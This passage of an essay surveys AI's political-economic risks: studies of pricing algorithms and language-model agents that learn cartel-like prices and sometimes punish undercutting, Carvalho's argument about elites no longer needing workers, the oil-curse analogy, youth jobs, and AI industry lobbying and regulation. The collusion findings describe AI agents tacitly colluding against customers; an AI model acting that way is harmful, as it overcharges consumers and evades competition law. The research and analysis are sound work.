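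Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the Wharton researchers use variants of the word "collusion" 322 times while denying any agreement, communication or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, but it also shows why the law may struggle, since competition law mainly targets agreements between people. If two programs reach a cartel's profits without an agreement, a regulator could prove that customers were losing money and still be unable to charge anyone with an offence.

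A better reason for doubt is how long the programs took to learn. The experiments by Dou and colleagues lasted from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds. At one round a second, the shortest would take almost eight months of continuous trading and the longest more than 1,500 years. Programs can train in a simulation first, but a real market might behave differently.

Newer methods learn to collude faster, at least when setting a shop's prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that two programs could settle on collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. In 36 percent of the simulations, the programs had learned to punish a one-off price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

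### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

High prices do not prove that programs are punishing one another. To test for punishment, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running simulated market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. With Q-learning programs, the rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cheated lost money. In a trading market like Dou and colleagues' noisier ones, the rival did not react and cheating was profitable, which fits the "artificial stupidity" explanation.

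Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, and the results depended on the rival each model trained against. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut. Those trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match the cuts. Pairs of models from either of the last two groups could earn the same cartel-like profits, but only the models that had learned to match cuts punished a cheat, and only in four of nine training runs.

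If the pricing programs do not punish undercutting, a newcomer can profit by charging less than the others, so competition may solve the problem without a regulator. If they do punish it, undercutting will be costly for newcomers and a regulator will probably have to step in. But a regulator could not tell from prices alone which case it faced.

Small choices by the seller can also decide whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), AI agents kept prices high when they were given rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that updated their pricing every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Most of the older learning programs tested also ended up competing. A regulator could therefore restrict the data that pricing software receives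 without banning the software, but checking only the model and its instructions would not be enough.

It is less clear whether a variety of AI models would protect customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents weakened collusion, except that a small model would often follow a larger one's lead. The agents also responded to a plain instruction not to collude. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing different models did not reliably disrupt collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out another benefit of variety. Markets can produce sensible prices even when traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent, but traders who use the same model may all make the same mistake.

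All these results come from simulations. The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software around 2017. The economist Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted it. This is consistent with collusion, though the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

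Governments have begun to respond to the easier cases. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it let competing landlords pool private information. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to limit its use of such data, and New York had outlawed rent-setting software of this kind a month earlier. These measures deal with competitors who share a supplier, but do much less about separate programs that learn on their own not to undercut each other.

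### When elites no longer need workers

Overcharged customers can still complain to a politician who wants their votes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which politicians and business owners would have little reason to listen to such complaints. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

Carvalho starts from the theory that Europe became democratic in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because elites gave up some wealth and power for fear of riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped production. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he adds that elites needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production. Surveillance could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments buy facial recognition technology after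 unrest, and that it helps prevent further unrest.

Elites might then dismantle pensions and public education, and they would have no selfish reason to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Even a willing government could struggle to raise the money. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays wages and buys food, and the state taxes each transaction. If the family instead used the factory to build robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, the state would have few transactions left to tax.

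Carvalho also fears that a few AI companies could come to control much of the economy. He thinks this would be less likely if AI were cheap enough for any country to run. But his main worry would remain, because the AI's owners would still not need workers.

Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho expects elites to dismantle democracy on purpose. His argument therefore depends on elites agreeing. They often don't, and he admits that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions. A party that is losing an election, for example, has a reason to court voters whether or not they have jobs.

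Retired people are a good test of the theory. Most no longer work, so they cannot strike, yet few politicians in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions. Their leverage comes from voting in large numbers. Carvalho could answer that workers keep in place the system pensioners benefit from, since their children's taxes pay for the pensions and any general who wanted to cancel elections would need soldiers to obey him. That is a fair reply, but the question then becomes whether elections still bind the powerful rather than whether people have jobs.

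His remedies concentrate on that. He would return competition law to its original purpose of limiting political as well as economic power, and he would have countries outside the United States develop their own AI. He would also fill some legislative seats by lottery, as ancient Athens filled its councils. Citizens chosen at random would owe nothing to AI companies, but they might rely heavily on AI for advice, which would give whoever supplied it influence over them.

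Another possibility is for people to get leverage from owning capital instead of from working. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect wages to become a much smaller share of income if AI can do every valuable task. They think only policies that share out the income from capital, such as computers and robots, would then reduce inequality for long. Governments could give everybody some capital, or tax its owners to fund a basic income. Shares with voting rights could also give people a say in what AI companies do, which a basic income would not. But share ownership is extremely concentrated now, and current shareholders would have to accept the change or lose a political fight over it.

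### What oil can and cannot show

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that, like *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares AI with oil. They expect AI to leave governments and companies everywhere with as little reason to invest in people as a state that lives on oil money has. They think firms will first stop hiring junior staff and then replace the layers above them, which they call "pyramid replacement".

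"The Intelligence Curse" calls for technology that protects people without concentrating power, AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions. It acknowledges that some oil countries have escaped the resource curse, including Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, is the best-known test of the theory that oil weakens democracy. It compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Ross suggested that this is partly because oil makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that often lead people to demand a say in government.

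Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because a country with oil may have been undemocratic for some older reason. They therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil income grew.

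Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took control of the industry, and the money began to help rulers stay in power. This is a plausible way to reconcile the findings, though the theory deserves some suspicion because it works only after a certain date.

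The dispute weakens the comparison, but part of it still holds. The evidence that oil helps existing dictators survive is fairly good, while the evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Andersen and Ross's reply also suggests that it matters who collects the money. Most of the income from AI now goes to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, so governments are still some way from depending on AI revenue.

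Alaska may be a better guide than the Gulf monarchies to what would happen in a democracy. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, has relied heavily on oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. This has not made Alaskans politically passive. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend in 2016 and failed to win a second term, although the cut was not his only problem. But Alaskans still work, and their state belongs to a larger country with its own courts and elections, a protection that residents of a whole country living on AI revenue would not have.

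### Jobs so far

Current employment figures are far from what Carvalho describes. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Pyramid replacement would look roughly like this at the start, but so would a period in which firms simply hired fewer beginners. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of a substantial effect. In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

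Even if AI caused the whole American gap, employers would still depend on nearly all their other workers. A group can also lose jobs without losing leverage if its remaining members are hard to replace. American dockworkers won a large pay rise and limits on automation after closing ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Screenwriters won restrictions on studios' use of AI after their 2023 strike. A strike by an online shop's customer service staff would probably be less successful if a chatbot could answer most of the messages.

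Strikes may therefore be a better early warning than the unemployment rate. If workers in several industries walked out and AI kept production going, they would have lost leverage even though most still had jobs. A fall in the pay of experienced staff would be another sign, because pyramid replacement should reach beginners first. Growiec and colleagues describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside a few uses such as coding.

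### AI companies and the voters

AI companies could gain the kind of leverage workers might lose. Carvalho points out that a company which supplied much of a country's thinking could go on strike by cutting off access to its models. He also expects governments to protect leading AI companies, because they want economic growth and fear falling behind China. As an early sign, he cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States, which its backers announced at the White House in January 2025.

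The industry has also tried to influence elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms despite their spending, while those in favour of safety did well. AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local contests. Transformer still thinks the Democrats' victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would have to sign it.

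These results count against the idea that AI companies have captured American politics, but they do not rule out subtler influence. Companies whose preferred candidates lose can still write much of the bill that follows, because they know more about the technology than legislators do. Anthropic's donation also means that voters who want strict rules now depend partly on money from a company that the rules would cover.

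Voters were more direct about data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, most of them proposals to restrict construction. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) found that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

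These votes show that people can have leverage over AI companies that does not depend on jobs. The companies need land, water and enormous amounts of electricity, and local residents can often refuse to provide them. A town has less power than a state, however, because a company can usually build in the next town, a freedom the railways lost once they had laid their tracks. Rejecting a data centre over electricity bills also does not directly change how the AI it runs affects a court or a benefits office, but it shows politicians that opposing the industry can be popular.

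The main national response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

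The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline may not be breaking any law. Together, these arrangements look more like negotiation between the industry and its regulator than compliance.

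Still, voluntary rules can be a first step. Outside auditors will learn things that Congress could later ask witnesses about under oath, and legislators may find it easier to require an existing practice than to invent one. Congress has also defied the industry before. Several AI companies had supported a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge some of the state laws in court.

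The AI industry seems to have considerable influence over the White House but much less over voters and Congress. This is far less control than the Southern Pacific railway had over its regulator in California. A better test will come after January 2027, when the new Congress takes over and legislators who won votes by criticising AI have to decide whether to pass any laws on it.

### What markets and voters can still correct

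Trading halts work well when work arrives too fast for people, because they stop the market until people catch up. Competition authorities can't pause the economy in the same way. A test like Tran and Yu's needs a working copy of each seller's software, and one online shop may change thousands of prices a day. Unlike a court, an authority has no queue of cases to count, so it could fall far behind without knowing.

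Crashes are easy to notice, but a customer who pays 5 percent too much sees only an ordinary price. Tran and Yu's method could expose such overcharging if the law gave regulators access to pricing programs. Lost leverage is even harder to detect, because no price or court record measures it. People may discover the loss only when they strike and production continues, or when they vote out a government and its policies stay in place. AI has not caused either of these on a large scale.

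Most of the damage to markets would be reversible. Exchanges can cancel trades, and a seller can remove its rivals' prices from its pricing software's data in an afternoon. Jobs would take longer to restore, because a firm that hires no beginners for ten years will have few experienced staff to promote.

Political leverage would be the hardest to recover, because a group needs some leverage to demand more. Workers replaced by AI would have to rely on their votes and on any legal rights and shares in the new wealth they had secured while employers still needed them.
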